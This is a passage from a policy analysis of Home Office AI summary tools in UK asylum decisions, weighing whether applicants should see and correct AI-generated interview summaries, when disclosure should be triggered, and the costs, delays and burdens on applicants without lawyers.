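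Without this distinction, a correction could harm him. An official might treat "I did not say four days" as another change of story, when the man is only repeating what the transcript already shows. Officials also must not hold it against him if he leaves a summary uncorrected. That does not make the summary his own statement, and he may have been unable to face reading it.

When the official opens the summary, the applicant's corrections appear beside the original text. After the decision, the authority keeps the original, the corrections and the log of what the official opened. If it refuses the claim, it gives the applicant this material but does not automatically send the summary to the appeal judge. The summary might anchor the judge, and the Home Office's representative might question the applicant about its wording. The applicant and his lawyer can decide whether the judge needs to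 see it.

Disclosing the official's query and the passages the tool returned would make more sense for APS. Most applicants could not tell whether an answer about journalists had left out a press union's report, but a specialist lawyer might. Norris has told Parliament that all questions put to the tool are logged and auditable, but he did not say whether the log includes the answers.

### Output that nobody relied on

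An authority could reasonably object to disclosing AI output that played no part in the decision. If the tool produced a summary automatically and the official never opened it, the summary could not have influenced that official, and sending it to the applicant would only create work and worry.

The case is harder if the official opened the summary but says they did not rely on it. The official may sincerely believe this and still have been influenced by reading "four days". A rule that required disclosure only when the official relied on the summary would also let the authority judge whether that had happened, and the applicant could not challenge that judgement without seeing the summary.

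A better trigger for disclosure is whether the official opened the output before deciding, which software can record. This would include many harmless summaries, but it avoids arguments about what the official was thinking. The applicant would still need the summary before the decision, so in practice an authority would send it whenever it planned to make it available to the official. Fairness in that claim would not require disclosing to the applicant a summary generated only after the decision, perhaps for statistics, although data protection rights would still apply.

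The duty should also be proportionate to the output. An applicant gains little from seeing an index that lists only answer numbers, or from learning that the official used a spellchecker. If the official intends to pursue a flag, they need to ask the applicant about it anyway.

### Cost, delay and applicants without lawyers

ACS saves a modest amount of time, which a cumbersome correction procedure could use up. In the pilot, the Home Office measured a saving of 23 minutes per transcript. If sending the summary took an official 5 minutes in every case, and one applicant in three sent corrections that took 15 minutes to consider, the procedure would take an average of 10 minutes per case, leaving a saving of 13 minutes.

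Interpreters and lawyers would cost more than the official's time. The Open Rights Group's lawyers cite a report in The Times that an asylum appeal costs about £4,000. If disclosure cost £100 per claim (an invented figure), it would break even if it prevented one appeal in every 40 claims. Suppose that 22 per cent of summaries are faulty, as in the Home Office's sample, and that disclosure prevented an appeal in one-tenth of those cases. It would then save £88 per claim, slightly less than it cost. This result depends heavily on the assumptions and leaves out the value of sparing someone a wrong refusal.

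Delay need not be a serious objection if applicants check the summary and the transcript in the same period. It is also unclear whether the tools have sped up the system as a whole. An Open Rights Group analysis, reported by Electronic Immigration Network, found that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 per cent. Many things besides ACS could explain this, but the Home Office has little basis in these figures for saying that a week for corrections would sacrifice a proven gain in speed.

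The Home Office did not plan for corrections to Helios, its border watch-list system. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* reports that in October 2024 staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer change the records. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system a year later. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and about 5,000 incorrect records had been removed. Helios is not an AI summary tool, and its errors were reported by border officers rather than applicants, but the episode suggests that people report far more errors once they have a working way to do so.

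Applicants without lawyers would find disclosure hardest to use. They may notice that a beating is missing from the summary but not realise that a remark about an uncle's political party matters to the claim. Checking a translated account of their own torture under a deadline can also be distressing. If the authority treated their silence as approval, disclosure would leave them worse off.

For applicants without legal help, an authority could ask an official who is not deciding the claim to compare the summary with the transcript. This check would take at least as much time as the summary saves. It would be simpler to make no summary for these applicants and have the deciding official read the transcript, which would add about 23 minutes per applicant.
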